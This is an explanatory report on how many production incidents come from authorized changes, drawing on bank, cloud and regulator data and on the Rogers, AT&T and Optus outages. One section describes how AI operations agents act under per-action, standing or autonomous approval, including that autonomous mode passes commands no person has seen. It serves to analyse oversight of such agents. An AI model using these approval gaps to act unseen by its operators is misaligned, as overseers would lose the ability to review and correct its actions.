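# How much harm comes from authorized changes, and what that means for approving AI agents' actions

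## What an authorized change is and how it reaches a running system

A production change is any alteration to a live software system, such as releasing new code, editing settings, moving data, granting permissions, adding capacity or replacing machines. Organizations make these changes all the time, and a person or an automatic check usually has to review each one before it takes effect. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026), a study of the bank ING, explains that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in effect since 2025, requires banks to record, test, assess, approve and verify their changes.

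Reviewed changes still go wrong. An incident is an unplanned interruption or loss of quality in a service, or a loss of data, ranked by severity; a postmortem is the written analysis an organization makes afterwards. Google attributes roughly 70% of its outages to changes, according to Kapel and colleagues. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, traced a quarter of high-severity incidents at the firms it examined to failed changes, and that committees at those firms had approved over 90% of the major changes they vetted. If most of the damage comes from actions that passed review, we need to ask what review achieves. The answer matters more now that cloud companies sell AI agents that repair live systems, and it depends on the meaning of several loosely used words, especially "authorized".

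### The life of a change

Suppose a bank wants its loan service to delete scanned documents that applicants uploaded but never submitted, once the files are 30 days old. The change adds one line to a configuration file, setting a retention value to 30. The bank's procedure can follow the five stages that Kapel and colleagues describe at ING, a bank where more than 15,000 engineers deploy thousands of changes a month.

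An engineer begins by recording in a ticket what will change, on which system, and when. The ticket is needed only if the organization controls that type of change. Under a control from the US standards institute NIST, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, the organization decides in advance which types it controls, and changes of any other type are not reviewed. A stricter version, in SPARTA's *CM-3(1)*, requires an automatic mechanism that blocks a change until the designated approvals arrive, and at this stage only that mechanism or the engineer can stop the change.

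Assessment and planning come next. ING's ticketing tool uses fixed rules to compute a risk score from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counts as high. The rules cover both the chance of failure, using factors such as past incidents and how many services the change touches, and the potential damage, using factors such as how critical the system is and how easily it recovers. The score goes to the approvers but doesn't block a change by itself. Its quality depends on what engineers entered in the ticket and in the bank's inventory of systems. The team can still rework or withdraw the plan.

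The change then waits at an approval gate, a point where an action is held until a person or an automatic check allows it. ING follows the four-eyes principle, under which at least two independent reviewers must approve each change. The product owner must also approve it, accepting its quality and risks. ING cancels changes that are not approved. Some other organizations also require approval from a change advisory board (CAB), a committee that reviews proposed changes in advance. At Stanford University, a normal change needs technical, business and CAB approval, according to Stanford UIT's *Change Types*.

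Implementation takes place in an agreed time window. *Making "Push on Green" a Reality* (Klein, Betser and Monroe, 2014) describes this process for a service at Google, where configuration changes went through the same kind of rollout as new code. The rollout system first updates a few "canary" instances in one datacenter, which are copies of the program that receive perhaps 1% or 0.1% of live traffic. It then runs smoke tests, which are quick checks that the main functions work. If a test fails, the system notifies the on-call engineer, who may roll the canaries back. If the tests pass, the system updates the rest of that datacenter, and after another round of tests it updates the other datacenters one by one. A staged rollout like this applies a change to a small part of a system first and extends it only while measurements stay healthy. This limits the blast radius, which is the most that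 one action can affect before something stops it. Once the rollout begins, the reviewers have finished their part, and the power to stop the change lies with the tests and the on-call engineer.

Finally, the team evaluates the result and, if the change does not work as expected, carries out its rollback or repair plan. It then closes the ticket with a code for success, success with problems, failure or cancellation. How much a rollback achieves depends on the action's reversibility, which is whether, how completely and how fast the team can restore the state before the action. The team can remove the loan service's new line from the file in seconds, but it may be unable to recover documents that the service deleted in the meantime.

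### Permitted, approved, policy-compliant, intended

Now suppose the loan service counts retention in hours, but the engineer thought it used days. The reviewers see a sensible ticket and a line ending in 30. The smoke tests pass because they upload a file and read it back immediately, and the canaries show no errors. Within two days, applicants who had paused halfway through an application find their papers missing.

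The action was permitted, because the engineer's credentials technically allowed it. It was an approved change, because it passed the review the bank requires. It was also policy-compliant, because the engineer carried it out according to every rule then in force. But nobody intended what it did. If the details had been slightly different, the change could have been permitted but not approved, or approved but not policy-compliant.

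| What happens | Permitted | Approved | Policy-compliant | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer follows every rule, with the value in the wrong unit | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The value is right, but the engineer skips the required canary stage | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The engineer makes the right edit with no ticket | yes | no | no | yes |
| Reviewers approve the right value, but the engineer's account cannot write to the file | no | yes | never carried out | yes |

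"Authorized change" can mean a change that was permitted, approved or compliant with policy, and a count of authorized changes is of little use unless the reader knows which meaning applies. Intended changes are the hardest to count, because access systems log credentials and ticketing tools log approvals, but the engineer's intention is recorded, at best, in the ticket's description.

Timing also makes the record less clear. Stanford's IT staff may make an emergency change to restore a failed service and get approval afterward. The change is permitted but not yet approved when the engineer makes it, and the ticket later looks the same as one for a change approved in advance.

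Approval can also come long before the action. ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services, classes changes as "standard" if they are low-risk, common and done by a set procedure. Approvers clear each type of standard change in advance, so individual changes of that type don't need peer or change advisory board (CAB) approval, according to ServiceNow's *Change types*. At Stanford, a type of change can become standard after going through the normal process at least three to five times without a problem. A template then fixes the tasks and leaves open only details such as a server name or a patch version.

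Klein and colleagues automated a different part of the decision. A recurring job at Google looked for configuration changes that touched a specific set of files and had approvals from the right people, then rolled them out automatically. Reviewers still approved the content of each change, but the decision to deploy it followed a standing rule. A change that goes ahead entirely on standing approval still counts as approved, even though no person looked at that particular change.

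### Triggers, causes and two fractions that sound alike

Automatic actions like these can go badly wrong even when nobody breaks a rule. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes how the company once retired a rack of servers that cached traffic near its users. The automation listed the rack's active machines and sent the machines matching that list to a process that erases disks. The erasure worked, but a later step failed, and engineers retried the whole procedure to find out why. By then the rack had no active machines, so the list was empty, and a bug made the software read an empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every such caching machine in the world. Because Google had spare capacity elsewhere, users noticed little beyond slightly slower responses, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

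The trigger of an incident is the event that sets it off, in this case the retry. The underlying causes are the conditions that let that event do harm, in this case the misread empty list and rate limits too weak to slow the erasure. Requiring approval for the retry would probably not have stopped it, because retiring a rack was routine, largely automated work and the reviewer would have seen a command that had just run harmlessly. A stricter rate limit would have contained the erasure no matter who ran the command.

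Google's postmortem template has separate fields for trigger and root cause, and the two give very different results for the same outages. In Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, releases of code and configuration make up 68% of triggers, but "deployment planning" accounts for under 7% of root causes, far behind faults in the software itself. Some incidents are not triggered by a change. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem* describes a fictional Shakespeare search engine that fails for 66 minutes when the discovery of a new sonnet brings a rush of users. Their searches set off a resource leak that had been too slow to notice under normal load. The leak was presumably introduced in an earlier release, which would not appear in a count of triggers.

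People also confuse the share of incidents that come from changes with the share of changes that cause incidents. The latter is the change failure rate, the fraction of changes that cause an incident or need urgent repair. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), the research program that surveys software delivery, defines it as the percentage of deployments that cause failures in production. One year at a hypothetical company shows how much the two shares can differ, assuming each incident has at most one change behind it.

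| One year at an invented company | |
|---|---|
| Changes made | 10,000 |
| Approved changes | 9,800 |
| Unapproved changes | 200 |
| Incidents | 300 |
| Incidents caused by approved changes | 180 |
| Incidents caused by unapproved changes | 20 |
| Incidents with no change behind them | 100 |
| Share of incidents caused by changes | 200 / 300 = 67% |
| Change failure rate | 200 / 10,000 = 2% |
| Authorized share (incidents caused by approved changes) | 180 / 300 = 60% |

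Changes cause two thirds of this company's incidents, even though 98% of its changes are harmless. Real figures can look just as contradictory. ING linked about 2.4% of its changes to incidents of the two highest priorities, which is compatible with Google's figure that changes cause 70% of outages. The share of incidents caused by changes can also rise without the changes getting worse. If the example company buys better hardware and its 100 other incidents fall to 20, changes will cause 91% of the remaining incidents.

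Approved changes cause 60% of the harm here because nearly all changes are approved, so that share is not evidence that review fails. Approved changes failed 1.8% of the time (180 of 9,800), while unapproved ones failed 10% of the time (20 of 200). This gap doesn't prove that review works, since people tend to skip it when they are in a hurry or a system is already failing, and such changes would be riskier anyway. The benefit of review is the harm it prevents, including harm from changes that reviewers turned down, which incident counts miss because a cancelled change causes no incident.

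### Operations agents and their approval modes

An operations agent is an AI system that diagnoses and changes live systems through tools, with or without a person approving each step. Microsoft sells one for its Azure cloud under the name SRE Agent. In Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* its cycle is to diagnose the problem, identify an action, check permissions, execute or propose the action, and verify the result. The worked example starts with an alarm at 3:47 in the morning: a production service is running short of memory. The agent finds usage at 94% after a two-hour climb, finds no recent deployment, retrieves a record of an earlier incident that a restart had resolved, and proposes a restart. Somebody presses Approve, the agent restarts the service, and memory use drops to 42%. (Whatever was eating the memory is still there. The restart ends the incident and leaves the cause alone.)

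The most cautious way to run such an agent is to give it read-only access, so that it investigates and reports while people make the changes. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, limited its agent to this until 25 August 2026, when it added what it calls directed actions. Actions that create or modify resources are still disabled by default, according to AWS's *What's new*.

An agent can also propose a change and wait for approval. AWS's agent pauses until an operator approves or rejects the change, then resumes (AWS, *ApprovalAction*). *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test on a deliberately broken network. After getting approval to add a missing route, the agent added it and the application recovered. Takayama had given the agent a very broad account role, but AWS treats the role as an upper limit and issues temporary credentials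 that cover only the approved operation. AWS also makes the agent refuse some operations, such as deleting resources, even when the role permits them and the operator approves. By December 2026, AWS had renamed the product AWS Ops Agent, and its *Document history* listed instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling it back.

Microsoft's equivalent, Review mode, requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails and posts messages without asking unless the customer adds further controls. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents but lists Autonomous as the default for a new incident response plan.

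People can give an agent standing approval by writing rules beforehand and letting it act within them without asking. Under Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, an administrator can allow any class of command, deny it or require the agent to ask first, and an allowed command runs immediately even in Review mode. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) sorts network operations into five generations. In the last, nobody approves individual actions, and safety depends on bounded authority, a contained blast radius and automatic rollback. At the highest level in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), humans likewise authorize the policy and its boundaries before operation begins. The rules can also have the agent refer a decision to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists irreversible operations, sensitive data and low confidence as signals on which an agent may stop and ask.

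When an agent acts freely, it plans and executes everything itself. At the highest level of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user has only an activity log and an emergency off switch. Microsoft's Autonomous mode gives the agent less freedom, because it still needs permissions and cannot run delete commands.

Microsoft's customers choose the mode for each response plan and each scheduled task, so the same agent can work in several of these modes on the same day. Microsoft advises starting in Review, watching the proposals for two to four weeks, and switching the patterns that the team consistently approves to Autonomous. This resembles Stanford's route to a standard change, except that Stanford counts runs that caused no problems, while Microsoft counts approvals. Stanford's template also fixes the tasks, whereas Microsoft advertises that its agent may answer the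 same symptom with a restart one time and extra capacity the next. A team that switches to Autonomous is therefore approving the agent's future choices along with a familiar action. Autonomous mode also automatically approves commands that an administrator marked "ask", so a change can count as approved under the definitions above even though no person has seen it.

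## How many incidents begin with a change

Authorized changes are a subset of all changes, so the share of incidents that begin with any change is an upper limit on the share that begin with an authorized one. Published figures for that upper limit range from 7.4% to about 70%, mostly because organizations differ in what they count.

### Counts near two thirds

The best-known high figure comes from Google, which found in thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017 that two kinds of production change triggered 68% of outages. Binary pushes, which put a new version of a program into service, accounted for 37%, and configuration pushes for 31%. Changes in user behavior came third at 9%, and hardware came last at 2%. Two smaller categories, "service provider change" and "capacity management", at 5% each, may also include production changes, since adding capacity alters a live system. Counting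 both would raise the share to 78%.

The 68% figure may also be too high. Google presents the list as its top eight triggers, yet the eight percentages add up to exactly 100. Its top five root causes add up to 88%, as expected for a partial list. Either other triggers caused almost no outages, or Google excluded those outages from the total when it calculated the percentages.

Another Google dataset shows how often failures happened during a change, which is a looser test than whether the change caused them. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analyzed all 103 postmortems that Google wrote about failures of its networks over two years. In nearly 70 cases, or about two thirds, a management operation such as a router upgrade or a software rollout was in progress on the part of the network that failed. The operation was not always the root cause. For example, if a link failed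 during maintenance that should have been safe because the network had spare links, Govindan and colleagues attributed the failure to the link. When they assigned each failure to one layer of the system in this way, management operations accounted for roughly a third.

Some of the overlap could be chance, because operations on these networks are frequent. *CAPA*, a later paper on Google's datacenter networks by Liu, Scott and colleagues, reports that each network undergoes a hardware repair every 35 minutes on average, and that at least 58% of outages in these networks since 2018 resulted from management operations. This figure is better evidence than the earlier count because the paper attributes the outages to the operations. It also depends less on somebody deciding that an event deserved a postmortem, because outages are defined by automatic probes that measure lost or delayed traffic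 against a set threshold.

The remaining high figure comes from an engineer at another company, who reports in *Incidents* (2019) that a change had preceded more than two thirds of just over 100 critical incidents. The engineer then studied several hundred incidents, sorting them by trigger and weighting them by their effect on customers. In that study, changes accounted for about a third of the impact. The two studies differed in sample, test and weighting, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences halved the figure.

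Three of these four results near two thirds are about Google, whose systems are unusually large and have enough spare hardware to survive many ordinary breakdowns. These three results are therefore weak evidence about a typical bank or hospital.

### A quarter or less in British finance

The FCA published several figures for the share of incidents caused by change in 2019, each based on a different set of incidents. Firms reported nearly 1,000 "material incidents" to the FCA that year, and change-related activity caused 17% of them (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021, *Implementing Technology Change*). In an earlier survey, covering October 2017 to September 2018, failed IT changes caused 20% of reported operational incidents (The Investment Association, 2021).

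The FCA also collected data directly from a sample of firms. Changes were the root cause of 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers and 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity, according to a passage from the review that Simmons & Simmons quotes. The FCA's own announcement gives only the second figure, rounded to a quarter. The FCA explains the gap by saying that failed changes can have a higher impact than incidents with other causes. That seems right, although each firm set its own threshold for "high severity".

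The totals behind these percentages are not all consistent. Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives 13,767 incidents from changes at the sample firms and a failure rate of 1.6%. Together these imply about 860,000 changes, fewer than the "over one million" that the FCA analyzed. Out-Law adds that 14% of the incidents, or around 80 per firm, affected customers, which implies about 24 firms. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* gives an average of 35,000 changes per firm, or 840,000 across 24 firms. The two estimates are close, and both fall short of one million, perhaps because the FCA could match only some of the changes to incident records.

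The 7.4% is harder to interpret. If the roughly 1,900 customer-facing incidents from changes were 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents, the firms had about 26,000 customer-facing incidents in total. But Simmons & Simmons says the FCA reviewed 20,000 incidents, and describes all of them as results of change. The percentages may come from different sets of firms, so 7.4% is best treated as only a rough indication.

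### Changes filed under other names

A low share can also result from how incidents are labeled. Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues studied 152 high-severity incidents in Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat and meeting service. Satarin (2023) summarizes their results in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*. The researchers attributed 13.2% of the incidents to deployment errors, 12.5% to configuration bugs and 27.0% to code bugs. Only the first category is plainly about changes. But engineers ended 47% of the configuration incidents with a rollback, from which the researchers infer that many of the bad settings were recent, and code bugs also reach users through a release. Changes account for 13% of the incidents if only deployment errors are counted, 26% if configuration bugs are included, and 53% if code bugs are included too.

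*Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* gives the study's main result as about 60% of incidents having causes other than code or configuration. That 60% includes deployment errors, so it isn't the share of incidents unrelated to changes. Incidents attributed to bugs can also involve changes. In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), 21% of the software bugs behind high-severity incidents involved changes of data format. For example, an upgrade to one component alters the layout of a database table, while other components that read the table still expect the old layout.

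Allowing several causes per incident removes part of the problem. For *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues spent more than four person-years labeling every contributing factor they could find in 2,051 high-impact incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, beginning in 2020. A bug from a code change contributed to 25% of the incidents, and a deployment problem contributed to 20%. Some incidents involved both, so the share with at least one of the two is between 25% and 45%.

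The average incident had about 3.6 factors, and the most common was a missing alert, at 34%. An incident with both a faulty release and a missing alert counts as "caused by a change", even though an alert might have let engineers stop it before customers noticed. Statistics that rest on one label per incident may also be unreliable. In the Azure study, Dogga and colleagues checked 1,241 postmortems and found that 29% of the root-cause labels engineers had assigned were wrong.

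### Old faults and other people's changes

Whether an incident counts as beginning with a change also depends on how far back the investigator looks. In one of Govindan and colleagues' cases, a router in the network that carries Google's control signals went out of service so that its power could be re-cabled. A backup should have taken over without disruption, but the handover took longer than the redundant controllers' timeout for contact with one another, and two of them took charge at once. A watchdog script resolved the conflict, but a software bug then left the new controller with inconsistent information about the switches, and the site stopped delivering traffic altogether.

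The re-cabling, a planned change, triggered the failure. The mismatched timers and the bug were already there, presumably from earlier changes that caused no trouble when they went live. The incident counts as maintenance if classified by trigger, but may well count as a software fault if classified by root cause. Almost every software failure begins with a change if traced back far enough, because somebody had to add the faulty code. The Azure study labeled bugs as latent in 7% of incidents, separately from the 25% it traced to a code change.

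Slow drift produces the same difficulty. *Incidents* attributes about a fifth of customer impact to machines whose settings had gradually become wrong through manual edits or faulty automation. One network switch had drifted this way, and nobody noticed until months later, when its partner failed and it could not take over. The first edit was a change, but the engineer counted drift as a separate trigger.

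A company's count of incidents caused by changes tends to leave out changes made by its suppliers. Third parties caused 18% of the incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and 22% of those came from a third party's technology change, according to Moyle and colleagues. That is about 4% of all reported incidents. If the FCA's 17% leaves them out, the full share for that year is 21%. The true figure could be higher, since most of the sampled firms did not track their suppliers' changes. In the Teams study, "dependency failure" made up another 16.4% of incidents, and some of those dependencies may have failed because their owners had just changed them.

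### Which incidents reach the record

Public reports of outages often leave out the cause. For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) searched the web for news of outages at 32 popular internet services, month by month from 2009 to 2015. They found 597 unplanned outages, and for 355 of them no source gave a cause. Upgrades contributed to 54 outages, which is 22% of the 242 with a known cause and 9% of all 597. The paper's own figure of 16% is a share of all cause labels, and an outage can have more than one label. Upgrades or configuration problems contributed to 81 outages, a third of those with a known cause, counting the seven that had both labels only once.

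Companies' internal records have gaps as well. Ghosh and colleagues dropped about 35% of the Teams incidents because they lacked a complete postmortem. Google's network teams write a postmortem only for a new kind of failure, so a bad operation that happens five times counts once. In the larger sample in *Incidents*, over 40% of the incidents ended by themselves while people were still investigating, and such incidents usually get no postmortem.

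Unexplained incidents can greatly affect the estimate. Suppose an organization cannot explain 40% of its incidents, and changes set off two thirds of the rest. The true share is 40% if changes set off none of the unexplained incidents, and 80% if they set off all of them. The lower end is probably nearer the truth, because the problems a bad release causes rarely go away on their own, and a release log makes the release easy to find. If so, collections of complete postmortems overstate the share of incidents that changes set off.

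Samples have a different bias when people choose which incidents to discuss. Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, studied 15 incidents from interviews with engineers and 15 from published reports. Ten of the 30 began with a deployment and 3 with an infrastructure change or routine maintenance, together 43%. Another 11 began when use outgrew some limit of the system. Deployments started 7 of the interview incidents and only 3 of the published ones, though with 15 of each the difference could be due to chance. The engineers tended to recall notable incidents, and companies publish reports on significant ones. Sillito and Kutomi do not claim that their sample is statistically representative.

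Newer reports from other industries mostly add context rather than a comparable percentage. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, collects telecom incident reports from national authorities. Its *Telecom Security Incidents 2022* (2024) analyzes faulty software changes separately from software bugs, which the Teams study does not do. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025) also weighs causes by user hours lost, so a rare but widespread failure can rank above a common small one.

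Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) finds that data center outages per site fell for the fifth year in a row. In the institute's survey of operators, configuration and change management failures were the most common cause of network-related outages. Data centers also have outages from power, cooling and IT system failures, so this ranking doesn't show what share of all outages is caused by changes.

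### How often a change fails

The change failure rate is much lower than any of these shares. At the FCA's sample firms it was 1.6% overall, 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency changes, according to Out-Law. Major changes caused 2,600 incidents, which implies that the firms made about 68,000 major changes, or 8% of all changes. Although major changes failed more often, they produced only 19% of the incidents caused by changes. The rest came from changes not classed as major.

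The low rate for emergency changes is surprising, because people make them in a hurry. The FCA suggested that firms are more alert to risk at such times. Its other explanation was that an incident is often already open when someone makes an emergency change. If the change makes matters worse, staff may add the new damage to the existing record, and the change will look successful.

DORA's surveys report much higher rates. In the 2024 report, the change failure rate was about 5% for the best-performing group, 20% for the second, 10% for the third and 40% for the lowest. Respondents estimate the rate for the main application they work on. The survey is useful for comparing many organizations that would never publish their records, and for seeing which practices go along with fewer reported failures. It cannot establish how many incidents took place or how severe they were, and respondents may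 disagree about whether a quick rollback was a failure.

Even if respondents remembered perfectly, the survey's rates would not be comparable with the FCA's. DORA counts deployments, and one deployment may contain many changes. If each change has a 1.6% chance of failing, independently of the others, a deployment of 20 changes has a 28% chance of containing at least one failure. DORA also counts any deployment that needs urgent repair as a failure, while ING's 2.4% covers only the most serious incidents.

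### The range

The evidence supports an estimate that between one quarter and two thirds of severe incidents begin with a change at organizations that change their software all the time. The lower figure is based on the FCA's high-severity incidents and the minimum for Azure, and the upper figure is based mostly on Google. The share is lower among all incidents that customers notice or that firms must report to a regulator, roughly 7% to 20% in British finance. These ranges reflect differences in definition and are not statistical margins of error. Most of the incidents date from before 2023, when people and conventional automation made the changes.

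| Source | Incidents or changes covered | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Thousands of postmortems, 2010–2017 | Release or configuration push as trigger | 68% of incidents |
| Govindan and colleagues | 103 distinct Google network failures over two years, published 2016 | Management operation in progress | About two thirds of incidents |
| Liu and colleagues | Google datacenter network outages since 2018 | Outage resulted from a management operation | At least 58% of incidents |
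| *Incidents*, smaller sample | Just over 100 critical incidents at one company, 2018 | A change came first | Over two thirds of incidents |
| *Incidents*, larger sample | Several hundred incidents at the same company, 2018 | Change as trigger | About a third of customer impact |
| Satarin | 152 severe Microsoft Teams incidents, published 2022 | Deployment errors; with configuration bugs; with code bugs as well | 13%; 26%; 53% of incidents |
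| Dogga and colleagues | 2,051 high-impact Azure incidents since 2020 | Code-change bug or deployment problem among the factors | 25–45% of incidents |
| Sillito and Kutomi | 30 selected incidents, published 2020 | Deployment, infrastructure change or maintenance came first | 43% of incidents |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 597 public outages, 2009–2015 | Upgrade among the causes | 9% of all outages; 22% of those with a known cause |
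| Simmons & Simmons, on the FCA | Incidents at sampled British financial firms, 2019 | Change as root cause | 7.4% of customer-facing incidents; 24% of high-severity ones |
| Moyle and colleagues, on the FCA | Nearly 1,000 material incidents reported in 2019 | Change-related activity as cause | 17% of incidents |
| The Investment Association, on the FCA | Operational incidents reported from October 2017 to September 2018 | Failed IT change as cause | 20% of incidents |
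| Out-Law, on the FCA | Production changes at sampled British financial firms, 2019 | Change resulted in an incident | 1.6% of changes; 3.8% of major and 1.5% of emergency changes |
| DORA | Survey respondents, 2024 | Deployment failed, by respondents' own estimate | 5–40% of deployments, depending on the group |

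## How many of those changes had been approved

Hardly any datasets record whether the change that caused an incident had been approved. Google, the FCA and the researchers who labeled Azure's incidents all published causes without separating approved changes from unapproved ones. The authorized share, the fraction of incidents caused by approved changes, therefore has to be estimated from how many incidents begin with a change and how many of those changes had been approved.

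### A bank that cancels unapproved changes

Data from the bank ING comes closest to answering the second part. Kapel and colleagues analyzed 175,000 closed tickets for changes that ING made to its live systems between November 2022 and October 2023. They linked about 2.4% of these changes, around 4,000, to an incident in the top two of the bank's five priority levels. These incidents ranged from a medium impact on one part of the business to disruption of critical processes across the company. ING cancels any change that isn't approved, so the changes linked to incidents had presumably all been approved.

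That conclusion comes from the bank's rules, not from a check of each ticket. For 23% of the changes, Kapel and colleagues also had release records with fields for the product owner's approval and for peer review of the code. They used these records to measure team performance but published no comparison of incidents with and without the approvals. The dataset also leaves out changes made without a ticket, such as when an engineer logs in to a server and edits a file. This omission is part of the reason the approved share is near 100%.

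The true rate is more likely above 2.4% than below it, because the method probably misses more harmful changes than it wrongly counts. Kapel and colleagues counted a change as harmful if its ticket number appeared in an incident's "Caused by Change" field, or if the description of the solution named it as the cause. Both depend on staff recording the number, and the researchers note that staff are under more pressure to resolve incidents than to complete the records. The method also misses lower-priority incidents and faults that surfaced only after the year ended. It can wrongly count a change if an engineer blames it by mistake. The researchers removed links to changes made after the incident, but wrong links to earlier changes would have remained.

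ING's data don't directly show what share of incidents were caused by authorized changes, because the study reports the number of harmful changes but not the total number of incidents. A change that caused five incidents counts once, and incidents not caused by a change aren't counted.

### Ten public failures

Public accounts of large failures sometimes describe how a change was reviewed. The ten well-known failures below, from 2017 to 2025, each began with a change or an automated action. The entries for Rogers, AT&T and Optus draw on public findings by outside investigators, and the other seven on the companies' own public explanations. "Unclear" means that the explanation does not show whether the change or action had been approved.

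| Failure | What set it off | Permitted | Approved | Policy-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, February 2017 | An engineer using an established playbook mistyped an input and removed too many servers | yes | unclear | unclear |
| Atlassian, April 2022 | A deletion script ran with the IDs of whole customer sites instead of one app | yes | yes, by peer review | apparently |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Staff deleted a routing filter | yes | yes, by implication | apparently |
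| AT&T, February 2024 | Staff connected misconfigured equipment | yes | no | no |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update passed an automatic validator | yes | yes, by an automatic check | apparently |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A policy change with blank fields crashed a service that checks requests | yes | unclear | unclear |
| Optus, September 2025 | A contractor's staff locked a gateway without first diverting its traffic | yes | yes, by peer review | disputed |
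| Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025 | Two automatic processes collided and left an address record empty | yes | apparently, by standing rule | apparently |
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | A faulty configuration got past automatic safety checks | yes | unclear | unclear |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A change to database permissions made a configuration file too large | yes | unclear | unclear |

All ten actions in the table were permitted, so all ten were authorized in the loosest sense. Five were approved or apparently approved, one was not, and four are unclear, so the total approved is between five and nine.

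Neither number should be read as a rate, because these cases were selected for being large, being set off by a change or an automated action, and having been explained by somebody. Any of those conditions could be related to whether a review took place. For example, a company may be more willing to publish a failure that its reviewers missed than one in which staff ignored the rules. Even a random sample of this size would give only a rough estimate. If nine of ten randomly chosen changes had been approved, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 56% to almost 100%.

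The cases are more useful for what they show about the word "approved". The telecom outages at Rogers in Canada and AT&T in the United States involved very similar failures, but only one of the changes behind them had been approved.

### Rogers: a high-risk change with a low rating

More than 12 million Rogers customers lost mobile, home phone or internet service on 8 July 2022, and service was not fully back until the next morning. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' report for Canada's telecom regulator, traces the outage to a filter that staff deleted at 4:43 a.m. while cleaning up the configuration of the distribution routers, which feed traffic into the core network. The core carries traffic between regions and out to the internet, and Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of upgrading it.

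The filter had limited how much routing information those routers passed on. Without it, they sent the core routers far more routes than the core routers could process. Rogers had set no limit on the number of routes a core router would accept, and within minutes the core routers ran out of memory and processing power and crashed. Mobile and fixed-line services shared a core, so both failed, and many customers could not reach the emergency number.

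Rogers first rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but its risk algorithm lowered the rating as phases finished without trouble. The rating fell to medium, and then to low for the change that included the deletion. A low rating meant that the change didn't need laboratory tests, extra scrutiny or approval from higher levels. Xona Partners don't say outright that someone approved the change, but they describe it as going through the process with less scrutiny than it needed, which implies ordinary approval at a lower level.

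The change also appears to have complied with Rogers' own policy, since the low rating waived the extra steps. The consultants judged the rating against industry practice, which calls for close scrutiny and a laboratory test when this kind of filter is changed. Rogers was at fault by that standard, but the fault lay in its rule, which the staff were following when they relied on the rating.

The algorithm wrongly treated the phases as repetitions of one another. Five successful phases were poor evidence about the danger of removing this filter. Stanford also relies on past success to classify a change as standard, but only success with changes of the same type.

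Recovery was slow for reasons that had little to do with approval. Engineers managed the routers over a network that ran on the failed core, and many of them relied on Rogers phones. The company had made several changes in the same maintenance window, so staff did not know which one to undo and needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

### AT&T: a change that skipped its review

AT&T's outage began at 2:45 a.m. on 22 February 2024, three minutes after an employee connected new equipment to the live mobile network. The work was routine and took place during a scheduled maintenance window. According to *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), by the FCC, the US communications regulator, the equipment was misconfigured, and neighboring equipment passed the error further into the network. The network then went into a protective mode that disconnected every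 device.

The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million voice calls, including more than 25,000 to emergency services. Staff undid the change in about two hours, but full recovery took at least 12 hours because all the phones tried to register again at once and overwhelmed the registration systems.

AT&T's procedures required a second person to review the configuration, but the FCC found that this review did not take place. One employee made the error, and another loaded the faulty configuration onto the network. AT&T's systems allowed the second employee to do this because they didn't check for approval, so the change went through unapproved and in violation of policy.

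The FCC's wording leaves open whether a manager or a ticketing tool had approved the change in some other way. If so, a company that counted any sign-off as approval might record the change as approved. Under the definition used here, it was not approved, because it did not pass the review that AT&T required.

The FCC believes that an adequate peer review should have stopped the error. That is plausible but not certain, since AT&T's laboratory tests also failed to reveal the misconfiguration and a reviewer might have missed it too. The investigators are more certain that proper controls on the neighboring equipment would have prevented the outage. AT&T added such controls across its network within 48 hours. It also changed its procedures so that maintenance cannot begin until somebody confirms that the required reviews are complete.

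Other carriers had this problem too. The FCC wrote in a later notice to the industry, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), that missing checks such as peer reviews and management approvals had contributed to recent outages, but it gave no count. The notice is still a reason not to assume from ING's rules that nearly every harmful change elsewhere was approved.

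### Optus: the wrong procedure, properly reviewed

On 18 September 2025, hundreds of people in Australia could not reach the emergency number, 000, because of a firewall upgrade at the carrier Optus. Engineers from the equipment maker Nokia, Optus's contractor, had upgraded 15 of 18 firewalls without trouble. They then took the sixteenth out of service to upgrade it, without first sending its traffic elsewhere. Ordinary calls were rerouted automatically but emergency calls were not, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post about the official review of the outage. The failure lasted almost 14 hours.

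Optus told a parliamentary inquiry that the correct process was to redirect traffic before locking the gateway. According to its submission, quoted in iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, Nokia staff had chosen an outdated procedure without the redirection step, and three Nokia colleagues had peer-reviewed it. The submission also said that callers from 605 phone numbers tried and failed to get through. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* links the failure to two deaths, while iTnews links it to at least three.

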